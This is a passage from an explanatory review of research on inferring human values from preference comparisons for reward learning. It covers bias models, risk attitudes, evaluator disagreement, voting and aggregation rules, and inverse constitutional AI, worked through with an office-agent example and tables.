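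A realistic explanation is probably longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. For example, it has to cover why anchoring seems to affect what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic explanation is longer, but they don't prove it. The whole argument also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the realistic explanation is the shortest.

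People nevertheless infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and argue that no amount of observation can supply them. Asking people to identify their own mistakes isn't neutral, because their answers vary with culture and with how the question is asked.

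Inferring values may therefore still be possible under the theorem, but every method depends on an assumption about how people make mistakes. The developer can state and defend this assumption but can't derive it from the choices.

### Assuming near-rationality or learning from known rewards

One reasonable assumption is that people are fairly good at getting what they want. This rules out the owner who reliably picks the worse morning. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) built this assumption into a neural network that learned how a person plans. They first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

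They also tried learning the biases from tasks where the person's reward function was known, then using them to infer the rewards in other tasks. Both methods assume that the person plans in the same way across all tasks. They tested both methods on simulated people moving around grids, some of whom were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to hyperbolic discounting, with and without random errors. They measured how much of the maximum reward an agent earned when it planned with the inferred rewards.

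| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that people are optimal | 67% |
| Assume that people are optimal apart from random error | 80% |
| Learn the biases, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
| Learn the biases from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learn the biases with neither form of help | 3% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. Without any assumption about competence, the network could explain the behaviour but inferred almost nothing useful about the rewards.

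Shah and colleagues were still cautious about learning biases, because the network planned poorly. When the simulated people were optimal, an exact planning algorithm earned 98 per cent of the maximum reward and the learned planners about 87 per cent. But the exact algorithm was not a general solution either, because it earned only 9 per cent when otherwise optimal people made random errors. The researchers recommended combining learning with what psychologists already know about particular biases.

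Biases are harder to learn from real people than from simulated ones. A developer who learned the owner's biases this way would have to assume, as when estimating β from practice tasks, that the owner makes the same errors when choosing by their own values. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases for different tasks.

### Asking questions with known answers

A developer can also mix in questions whose answers are already known. To measure the effect of the confident paragraph, the developer could show the owner two summaries of the same morning, one with the paragraph and one without. If the owner picks the one with the paragraph 73 per cent of the time, the paragraph adds one point to a summary's score. Subtracting that point from the scores of A and C brings the penalty for an unapproved action back to two points.

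This requires assuming that the paragraph has the same effect when the mornings differ, and that it ought to have no effect. An owner who likes agents to explain themselves would object to the correction, and the data would look the same. The second assumption is easier to justify for questions of fact. UK AISI's agenda, for example, proposes giving less weight to raters whose confidence doesn't match their accuracy, in settings where someone could in theory establish the quality of the work. No such standard exists for how many minutes an unapproved action is worth.

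### Biases that make values easier to infer

The remaining approach is to model the bias explicitly and fit the reward under that model. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this with simulated people, each made by changing one part of an optimal planner. Some discounted the future too steeply, some believed that good outcomes were more likely than they are, and some overestimated or underestimated their control over events. Others felt losses more strongly than gains or cared only about the most intense moment of an experience.

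When the learning system was given the type and strength of the bias, it often learned more from biased people than from perfectly rational ones. In small random environments, this was true at some strength of every bias except the distorted response to gains and losses. This can happen because a biased person's behaviour can depend more on what they value than a rational person's does.

Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a driver merging into traffic. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars however much they care about speed, so the manoeuvre reveals almost nothing about their preference. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if speed matters enough to them, and otherwise merges. There were four candidate reward functions, and so two bits to learn. The drive revealed about 1.0 bits when the driver planned three steps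 ahead, 0.8 with five and 0.01 with seven. The researchers also proved that in some tasks rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while behaviour with the usual random errors reveals everything.

These gains depend on having the right model. When the system treated a biased person as rational apart from random error, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. One simulated person was too short-sighted to notice a distant reward and walked to a nearer one. The system inferred that the nearer reward was worth almost as much as the distant one, or more.

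If the system assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, it usually still did better than with the random-error model. For short-sighted people, it did better even when it assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness. These results came from simulated demonstrations in simple tasks, where each simulated person had one bias. Real people have many biases at once, and Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can't check the inferences against real people's true reward functions because nobody knows them.

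### How much a small error in the model matters

Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely accurate, so it matters whether a mostly accurate model gives a mostly accurate reward. The answer depends on the kind of error. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan proved that a small bias of the worst possible kind can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also found conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model.

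Pairwise choices show how both can be true. Suppose an owner accidentally presses the wrong button once in 100 comparisons, and the developer's model doesn't account for these slips.

| True difference in score | Choices for the better option, with slips | Difference the developer infers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 72.6% | 0.98 |
| 6.9 | 98.9% | 4.5 |

The same slip rate hardly changes the estimate for the close call but reduces the estimate for the strong preference by a third. If the true difference were 10 points, the developer would infer about 4.6, and would infer about the same for any larger difference. An exchange rate based on a tie would still be accurate, but the developer would underestimate how bad a disaster is.

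Lang and colleagues studied evaluators who see only part of a run. They proved that if the comparisons and a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs would together determine the returns up to an added constant, then a small enough error in that model causes at most a proportional error in the inferred returns. The factor of proportionality can be large, and the theorem doesn't apply when different returns fit the same choices, as in the example with the suppressed errors.

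### Letting β depend on the answer

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, correct for bias by giving each answer its own β. A language model estimates the probability D that the response a person chose reflects a cognitive bias, and the method sets

β = σ(k[θ − D])

θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, an answer with D at 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D at 0.9 gets a β of 0.02. The first answer then has roughly 50 times as much influence on the fit as the second. A single β for all answers can't do this, because it scales every answer equally and leaves the majority in charge.

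Horter and colleagues used two collections of questions designed to trigger biases. A typical question describes Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, although it can't be more likely than the first. For each question, the researchers paired the correct answer with a biased one and generated preference labels that favoured one or the other in fixed proportions. They then fitted reward models to the labels and used these to train language models. The table gives the results on 2,900 test questions from the larger collection, on which the original language model was right 42 per cent of the time.

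| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with β set for each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With β fixed, the trained model adopted the majority's bias almost completely, as expected when errors don't average out. Setting β for each label prevented most of this, and the model's score on a separate test of truthfulness hardly changed.

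The correction works only as well as the language model can detect bias. The proportion of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the model identified correctly more than 85 per cent of the time, but by at most one point for the four where its accuracy was close to chance. The method also needed some correct answers in advance. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find and reverse judgements that the model consistently got backwards, and chose the k and θ that best separated correct from biased answers.

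The researchers constructed the labels instead of collecting them from people, so the experiment shows that the method can recover correct answers from a biased majority, but not how often real evaluators are biased in this way. Every question also had an answer that counted as correct. If the owner of the office agent says that an unapproved action is worth 20 minutes, a language model has no comparable basis for calling the answer biased. Reducing β on the language model's advice would replace some of the owner's values with the model's. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and defend the method only for situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

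### Attitudes to risk

People also respond to risk in ways that expected return doesn't capture. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, describes two of these tendencies. People feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and they give rare events more weight than their probability warrants. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, put the theory inside the Bradley–Terry formula. In their model, a gain of x points feels like x^α, a loss of x points feels like λx^η, and a probability p gets the weight

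w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

The settings come from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, with α and η at 0.88 and λ at 2.25. The exponent in the weighting formula is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

The earlier shortcut of sending a file without checking the address gains one point or loses 49. If one file in 100 goes to the wrong address, the shortcut is worth 0.5 points on average, compared with zero for checking. Under prospect theory, though, the 1 per cent chance gets a weight of 5.7 per cent and the loss of 49 feels like 69, so the shortcut feels like a loss of about three points. With β at 1, an owner who chooses this way picks checking 95 per cent of the time, while an owner who goes by expected return picks it only 38 per cent of the time.

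A developer who assumes expected return and knows what a minute is worth will infer from the 95 per cent that the owner loses about 400 points when a file is misdirected, roughly eight times the true figure. An agent with that reward would put far too much effort into avoiding such mistakes.

Tung and colleagues tested both assumptions in a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians, where collisions were rare but serious. They ran each of the robot's possible actions 50 times to find its range of outcomes, then had simulated users choose between actions. When the users followed prospect theory, a fit that included the theory led to clearly better choices of action than one based on expected return, and it kept improving with more data. When the users chose by expected return, the simpler fit did better, because the extra parameters made learning less efficient. No people took part, so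 the study doesn't show which model describes people who evaluate robots.

The two fits also model caution differently. The prospect theory fit separates the owner's dislike of misdirected files from their sensitivity to risk, and the developer then has to decide whether the agent should share that sensitivity. The agent should take the shortcut if the sensitivity is an error, but check every address if the owner really wants to avoid small chances of serious harm. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a study of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break the rules of expected utility. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A developer could likewise explain the odds to the owner and ask again, but would still be assuming that the second answer is closer to the owner's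 values.

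## When evaluators disagree

Most of the examples so far had a single owner, but developers usually collect choices from many people and fit one reward function to all the choices. If those people want different things, the fitted reward function may not match what any of them wants.

### One reward for ten people

Suppose the office agent now works for a team of ten. All ten value a saved minute at 0.1 points and choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with β at 1. For seven of them an unapproved action costs one point, and for the other three it costs six. Morning A saves 20 minutes more than B but includes an unapproved action, so seven people favour A by one point and three favour B by four. On average, B is better by half a point:

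0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5

But A wins slightly more than half of the pooled choices:

0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−4) = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 ≈ 0.52

A reward fitted to these choices puts A ahead by 0.07 points, so the agent will skip approval. This happens because the logistic function flattens out. A one-point preference moves a person's choices 23 percentage points away from an even split and a four-point preference moves them 48, so the stronger preference has only about twice the influence. *The Sign Estimator* (2026) makes the same criticism of the standard approach, which can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

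The pooled choices also do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, even though each team member's choices do. C beats A 73 per cent of the time, because everyone agrees that ten more minutes are worth a point, and C beats B 63 per cent of the time. Fitting two weights to the comparisons with B, as before, gives 0.047 points per minute and −0.87 per unapproved action. All ten people value a minute at more than twice that. The weights imply that an unapproved action is worth about 19 minutes, but the true figure is 10 minutes for seven people and 60 for the other three. The weights also predict that C beats A only 61 per cent of the time. Unlike in the case of the confident summaries, the comparison left out of the fit does reveal a problem here, though not its cause.

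### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define "hidden context" as anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the evaluator's identity or the criterion they were told to judge by. They prove that, when there is hidden context, the standard fit ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the other options. The theorem assumes that every pair appears equally often and that the model can give each option any score.

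| Morning | Score for seven people | Score for three people | Average score | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 39% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 43% |
| C | 3 | −2 | 1.5 | 68% |

A wins 52 per cent of its direct comparisons with B, but the Borda count ranks B higher because B does better against C than A does. If the developer removed C from the data, A would rank above B. The fitted order of two mornings can therefore depend on which of the agent's other mornings are in the data.

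With all three mornings, the Borda order happens to match the order of the average scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the two orders must match if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. Without such an assumption, no method can always recover the order of the averages, even from unlimited anonymous comparisons.

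Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly better for the majority and much worse for students who can't afford college without it. The researchers add that giving extreme preferences their full weight could also be dangerous, since a few people with very strong preferences could decide what everyone gets.

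The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. A team member who wants C to finish ahead of B can pick A over B, even if they think B is better, because every loss lowers B's count.

To detect hidden context, the researchers fitted a distribution of scores to each response instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which some evaluators had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. In models trained on only one kind of judgement, the text of the responses explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77 per cent for harmlessness. In a model trained on both kinds without labels, it explained only 53 per cent.

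They then scored each response by the bottom 1 per cent of its distribution, which penalises responses that people disagree about. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, one version of the method preferred the harmful answer 32 per cent of the time with average scores and 13 per cent with the cautious scores. An ordinary reward model did so 25 per cent of the time. Using the cautious scores didn't reduce accuracy in judging helpfulness. A developer can see from a wide distribution that a response is contentious, but not who objects to it or why.

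### Lasting disagreement or a forced choice

Evaluators might split evenly between two agent behaviours because everyone is choosing at random, because half always pick one and half always pick the other, or because nobody has a preference but they have to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proved that no number of anonymous forced choices can distinguish between these cases.

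Asking the same people again helps separate random disagreement from lasting disagreement. If disagreement is only random, one person asked twice will give different answers as often as two different people do. Any gap between the two rates measures lasting disagreement. In the team of ten, two randomly chosen answers about A and B differ 50 per cent of the time, but the same person's answers differ only 29 per cent of the time, so much of the disagreement is lasting. An option to abstain measures the share of answers that express no preference. A developer needs both kinds of data to separate all three explanations.

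The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. Random error can be averaged out, lasting differences between evaluators may justify separate rewards, and frequent abstentions suggest that the question needs more detail. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues found that a rule based only on anonymous choices picked the right response barely more often than chance, while one that also used repeats and abstentions picked it reliably. They generated the data from their own model, so the simulations do not show how well the method works with people.

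The model assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent and that people without a preference effectively toss a coin. An evaluator who remembers and repeats an earlier answer would therefore look like someone with a lasting preference. The kidney study described earlier guarded against this. Its participants still usually repeated their answers on the cases where they disagreed with one another, which suggests that much of that disagreement was lasting.

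### How many kinds of evaluator there are

Even if disagreement is lasting, pairwise choices may not reveal what kinds of people are behind it. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this with two equally large groups whose weights are exact opposites. Whatever the difference in score, z, the pooled probability is

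0.5 × σ(z) + 0.5 × σ(−z) = 0.5

Suppose half of a team wants speed and half wants control. The first half scores a fast morning at 2, a middling one at 0 and a careful one at −2, and the other half reverses the scores. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if nobody had a preference. Asking people to pick the best of all three options can tell these two cases apart.

| | Any pair | Picks fast from three | Picks middling from three | Picks careful from three |
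|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed halves | 50–50 | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Everyone indifferent | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Few people pick the middling morning if the team is divided, because it is nobody's favourite. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from economics to show that if an unlimited number of people each choose once among three options, their choices determine the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features, the options to vary widely enough, and the options each person sees to be unrelated to that person's weights.

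Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* for scores that follow a normal distribution across people. Pairwise choices are compatible with infinitely many patterns of correlation between the scores, but choices among three options determine the pattern. These correlations would let an agent use a person's answer to one question to predict their answers to others. An agent might learn, for example, that people who object to unapproved emails usually object to unapproved meetings too.

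A developer can instead determine each person's weights directly by asking that person about many different pairs. In the office example, two well-chosen pairs, repeated often enough, would be enough to determine the two weights. But the number of pairs needed grows with the number of weights, so this method is impractical for a large model.

Having people choose among three options instead of two has so far brought a modest practical gain. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and collected one choice from each simulated person. For the two opposite personalities, their method predicted 58 per cent of choices when the simulated people chose among three phrases, compared with 52 and 55 per cent when they chose between two. Models trained with the true personality labels and plenty of data reached 76 and 77 per cent.

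### Majority cycles

Sometimes a group's choices don't fit any single score, even when each member is consistent. Suppose three colleagues rank three ways for the agent to handle a client's complaint.

| Colleague | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Refund the client | Send an apology | Ask the manager |
| Support | Send an apology | Ask the manager | Refund the client |
| Finance | Ask the manager | Refund the client | Send an apology |

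Two of the three evaluators prefer a refund to an apology, two prefer an apology to asking the manager, and two prefer asking the manager to a refund. No set of scores can agree with all three majorities, because the refund would have to score higher than itself. The standard fit gives all three options the same score and so predicts an even split for every pair, although each pair splits two to one. The 18th-century philosopher Condorcet described such cycles in voting.

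A reward model might miss this cycle because it scores a numerical summary of each response, called a representation, which may leave out differences between responses. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that a more detailed representation can expose such a cycle without reducing the total error. If the representation doesn't distinguish the refund from asking the manager, the two count as one option, which wins half of its comparisons with the apology on average. Giving each option a single score fits that result perfectly, but only because the model has lost information. A representation that separates all three options exposes the cycle, but the best scores still predict an even split for every pair, and the total error is the same as before.

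Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable loss is always the sum of two parts, one from differences the representation misses and one from comparisons that no single score can satisfy. As the representation becomes richer, the first part shrinks and a lower bound on the second rises. In data on jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues, the first part fell and the second rose as they added dimensions, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. Beyond that number, the total shouldn't rise if the reward is fitted perfectly, because a richer representation can reproduce any score that a coarser one allows. The increase probably comes from limits on the fit. The theorem is therefore better evidence that more detail cannot remove a disagreement than that more detail makes a reward model worse.

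### Separate rewards for people or groups

The most direct solution is to give each person their own reward. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes a way to do this with few answers from each new person. A developer first uses a large dataset to learn a handful of shared reward functions, then models each person's reward as a weighted sum of them. For a new person, the developer only has to estimate the weights, and Freedman cites research in which ten comparisons were enough. With simulated people and six known moral dimensions, the fitted rewards ranked 86 to 91 per cent of response pairs correctly.

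Building a separate reward for each person from a shared set of functions requires the developer to know who gave each answer, which many datasets don't record. It also fails for anyone who cares about something the shared functions leave out. And if ten people share one mailbox, the agent still has to combine ten rewards into a single decision about each email.

Chidambaram and colleagues reduce the number of rewards by sorting people into a few groups. Their algorithm starts with a rough model for each group and estimates how likely each person is to belong to each group. It then retrains the models with DPO, weighting each person's answers by those probabilities, and repeats both steps. The developer has to choose the number of groups and train a model for each, and the result can depend on the starting models. When the researchers simulated users from opinion polls in four countries,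 the grouped models predicted choices better than a single DPO model for Britain and Pakistan but slightly worse for Indonesia and Mexico.

The method combines the groups into one policy by minimising the largest regret of any group, where regret here means how much worse off the group is than under its own best policy. For the team of ten, choosing C leaves the three cautious people three points worse off than B, their favourite, while choosing B leaves the other seven two points worse off than C. The rule therefore picks B, although C has the highest average score. Group size doesn't affect the calculation, so the agent would still choose B if only one person in a thousand were cautious. In the simulation with four countries, the worst-off group's regret was 1.73 under this rule and 3.18 under ordinary DPO.

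### Estimating the average

Another option is to aim for the highest average score. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, treat the average as the best target for a single model, but find that learning it efficiently requires some information about who gave which answer. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how badly a method can miss this target. They divide the best possible average utility by the average the method achieves, and take the worst case. With unlimited choices, and utilities on a fixed scale, this ratio can still be at least

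(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

That is about 1.1 if β is 1 and 5 if β is 10. The problem gets worse as people choose more reliably, because their choices then reveal less about how strong their preferences are.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, recover the average preference from anonymous choices by also recording how long each one took. Their formula estimates a person's preference from a single choice and its response time. They derived it from the drift-diffusion model, in which faster choices suggest stronger preferences. Each estimate is very noisy, but the errors cancel out over many people, even if each person answers only once.

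A test of the method used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The aim was to recover the average of the weights fitted to each participant separately. On a measure where 1 means the weights are in exactly the right proportion, the new method, which uses response times, reached about 0.998, while the standard fit levelled off at about 0.994. Because the standard fit was already nearly right, this is weak evidence that response times would matter much in practice. Standard datasets for training language models don't record response times, and they didn't help when Kaufmann and colleagues tried them on real annotators.

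The method also assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before choosing. This matters because choices alone do not put different people's scores on a common scale. The three cautious members of the team might favour B by only one point and choose with β at 4. Their choices would be the same, but the average would now favour A by 0.4 points. Echenique and colleagues rule this out by assumption. If the assumption is wrong, people get more influence over the result just by answering faster.

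### Voting

Voting rules avoid the problem of scale by ignoring how strong each preference is. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, study a rule that picks at random from a set of options, with probabilities chosen so that no alternative beats the pick more than half the time on average. For the client's complaint, the rule gives each option a probability of one third. For the team of ten, it always picks C, because C beats both other mornings. The Bradley–Terry fit may not rank such a winner first.

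Small changes in who votes can shift the probabilities sharply. When Khalaf and colleagues applied the rule to Arena's votes on language models, it selected a single model that did noticeably worse among users of some languages. They proposed instead maximising the lowest win rate across groups, which spread the probability over four models and improved the result for the worst-served group. The developer still has to decide which groups to protect, and users have to accept an agent that may handle the same complaint differently on different days.

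*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020), an older proposal, also used random selection. It started from a survey in which 289 people chose between fictional patients. Earlier work had pooled the answers into one Bradley–Terry score per type of patient, so the same types always came first, although some participants disagreed. Freedman instead fitted a distribution of weights and drew a new set each time a donor and patient joined a simulated exchange. The resulting matches ranked higher by the drawn weights, and the number of transplants did not fall. The higher ranking is partly automatic, because the exchange used the same weights to choose the matches.

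In Freedman's 2026 method, a jury of 30 personal reward models ranks the agent's possible responses, and a voting rule picks the winner. The simulated jurors had moral views that Freedman assigned to the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. With a mixed jury, they agreed in only one of three cases. On a question about gender equality, two of the rules usually chose the 16th-century jury's favourite response and the other two chose the 20th-century jury's.

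### Whose preferences count

The choice between averaging, minimising the worst regret and counting votes depends on what one considers fair, so better statistics can't settle it. The three rules can lead to different results for the team of ten even when everyone's scores are known. Arrow's impossibility theorem states that no voting procedure based only on rankings can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable requirements, so choosing a rule also means choosing which requirement to give up.

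The developer also decides whom to ask. The kidney survey used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, while a committee sets the priorities for the actual US exchange. Freedman objects that a committee excludes most of the people the exchange serves, but a survey of online workers does too. In the college example, the developer could give low-income students more weight, but would first have to decide that their need justifies it.

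Some of the people affected by an agent's behaviour may never evaluate it. The team's clients receive the unapproved emails and bear some of the harm when a file goes astray, but only the team compares the mornings. A method could estimate the preferences of all ten members perfectly and still give the clients no say. Whether they should have one is a question for the team, its clients and perhaps the law.

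## From a fitted reward to named values

A fitted penalty of two points for an unapproved action doesn't show whether the office agent's owner wants to stay in control or worries about clients' privacy. Researchers have tried to identify the values behind such numbers, either by naming the values first and fitting a weight to each or by having a language model write principles that would explain the choices.

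### Learning what a value means, then how much it counts

A name like "control" is too vague to fit a weight to, because it doesn't specify whether moving a meeting without asking takes as much control from the owner as making a payment without asking. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the problem into two steps. First, people compare trajectories on one value at a time. For example, the owner would judge which of two mornings left them more in control, ignoring the time saved. A neural network learns a separate reward for each value from these answers. Second, the method keeps those rewards fixed and infers how much each value counts for a particular person from that person's overall choices or behaviour. The paper's tests used behaviour for this second step.

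This turns the usual Markov decision process into a multi-objective one, in which each step earns a list of rewards, one per value:

R(s, a) = (R₁(s, a), R₂(s, a), …, Rₘ(s, a))

Adding up Rᵢ over a trajectory gives its alignment with value i. The person's overall score for the trajectory is

w₁ × alignment with value 1 + … + wₘ × alignment with value m

The value weights, w₁ to wₘ, represent how much each value counts when values conflict. None can be negative, and the method scales them to add up to one.

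In the paper's example, a short route through a city scores −1.8 on efficiency, which measures time, and −2.0 on sustainability, which measures fuel. A highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability scores the city route at −5.6 and the highway at −5.4, so takes the highway even though it scores worse on efficiency. The driver would make the same choice at any ratio below about 2.7, so the choice only sets an upper limit on the ratio. The ratio also depends on the units. Halving the time unit would double every time score and halve the same driver's weight on efficiency, so saying that someone cares twice as much about efficiency means little until the units are fixed.

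Error-free picks show which trajectory is better on a value but not by how much, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ask for graded answers between 0 and 1 in the first step. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these answers into differences in score, so 0.73 means that one trajectory scores one point higher than the other. In ordinary reward fitting, 0.73 would be the share of times a person picks that trajectory, but here it is a single stated judgement. Few people could give such figures directly, so the researchers suggest having them rate each trajectory on a scale and using the difference between the ratings.

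### Two simulated tests

The first test simulates firefighters in a burning building, who choose between actions such as evacuating people and containing the fire. Their two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means putting saving lives above almost everything else. The second simulates drivers on a part of Shanghai's road network with 714 segments. Their three values are sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The researchers varied how much weight the simulated people gave each value and checked whether the method could recover those weights.

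| | Firefighters | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of trajectories compared | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Pairs ranked correctly with the learned meanings and the true weights | 98.7–99.5% | 100% |
| Largest error in any weight | 0.002 | 0.22 |
| Pairs ranked correctly with the learned meanings and the learned weights | 99.2–99.6% | 95.0–99.8% |

The experiments used only simulated people, and in the second step the method had access to each one's exact policy instead of a sample of their behaviour. The results therefore show how well the calculation works when its demanding assumptions hold. Someone must already have listed every relevant value, and everyone must roughly agree on what each one means. Values must trade off at constant rates, and people must act only on these values, except to break ties. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues doubt that a multicultural society would share one meaning for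 each value. They also note that weights may change with context, as when a driver who usually favours efficiency switches to sustainability in a crowded district.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) is a related paper by some of the same researchers that uses simple choices instead of graded answers. Each person makes these choices on each value and overall, and the method groups people with similar weights. In a firefighting task with 15 simulated people, the learned groups reproduced 97 per cent of overall preferences. In a driving task with 28, they reproduced 91 per cent, but the learned meaning of comfort matched only 75 per cent of judgements about comfort. The method collects new comparisons as the agent learns. A version that learned the rewards from a fixed set of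 comparisons produced incompetent policies in both tasks.

### When two values rise and fall together

The large errors in the drivers' weights came from overlapping values. One simulated driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The method inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, but those weights led to the same routes, apart from ties. Fast roads in the simulation saved both time and fuel, so taking one was evidence for either efficiency or sustainability. The errors probably also arose because the drivers always took their best route, whereas occasional mistakes would have shown how close the alternatives were.

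In the office agent example, suppose that every unapproved action in the owner's comparisons was an email that revealed something about a client. Each email reduced both the owner's control and the client's privacy, so the choices determine only the combined penalty of two points, not how it is split between them. To separate the two values, the developer needs a morning on which an unapproved action reduces one but not the other. Morning E is the same as A, except that its unapproved action rearranges the owner's own files and affects no client.

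| Penalty for loss of control | Penalty for loss of privacy | Picks A over B | Picks C over B | Picks E over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 0 | 2 | 50% | 73% | 88% |

A few dozen comparisons of E with B would begin to separate these explanations, but more comparisons of A, B and C never would. A handful of comparisons of E with B would be too few. Suppose the value of a minute is known, and 95 of 100 comparisons are of A with B and the other five are of E with B. The standard error is then about 0.2 points for the combined penalty, but at least 0.9 for the control penalty.

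The difference matters when the owner asks the agent to tidy up those files. With the first set of weights, the agent should ask before each change unless skipping approval saves more than 20 minutes, while with the third it never needs to ask.

A developer can find pairs like E and B by collecting several sets of weights that fit the data and searching for behaviours they rank differently. In the road network, the driver's true and inferred weights agreed on the best routes but disagreed on about 5 per cent of randomly chosen pairs. Asking about worse routes could have revealed these disagreements, but watching the driver for longer would not have.

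### Principles in plain language

A developer who has a large collection of choices and no idea what lies behind them will find it hard to name the values in advance. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model judges responses by it. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from the judgements instead. It uses a language model to propose principles and looks for a short constitution that would reproduce those judgements.

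A language model first takes one comparison at a time and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to every pair and votes for the first response, the second or neither. By default, the method drops principles that apply to fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the best few.

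Findeis and colleagues extracted constitutions from 65 human-labelled pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o already shared most of the annotators' preferences, so it predicted their choices about as well without a constitution as with one, and the test provided little evidence about whether the principles were right. The researchers then reversed all the labels. GPT-4o agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66 per cent with one, an improvement that must have come from the principles.

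A constitution has no value weights, however, so something else has to settle conflicts between its principles. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) compared the choices of a language model that read the whole constitution with a majority vote of its principles. The two agreed 73 per cent of the time. Different language models applying the same principle to the same pair also agreed 73 per cent of the time, while a single model agreed with itself 81 per cent of the time. Rewriting weak principles with the help of counterexamples raised agreement between the language model and the majority vote to 78 per cent, but the constitutions still reproduced only about 65 per cent of people's choices, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

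Clifford and colleagues also found that constitutions with substantially different content could reproduce the choices equally well. This is the same problem as with the overlapping values, but it is harder to spot because a fluent list of principles looks like an explanation.

Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratic ICAI* that a single explanation of each choice misses much of the nuance in complex decisions. Their method has several personas debate each comparison and draws principles from the competing rationales. This gives the developer more candidate explanations, but the debate can't establish which of those explanations influenced the evaluator's choice.

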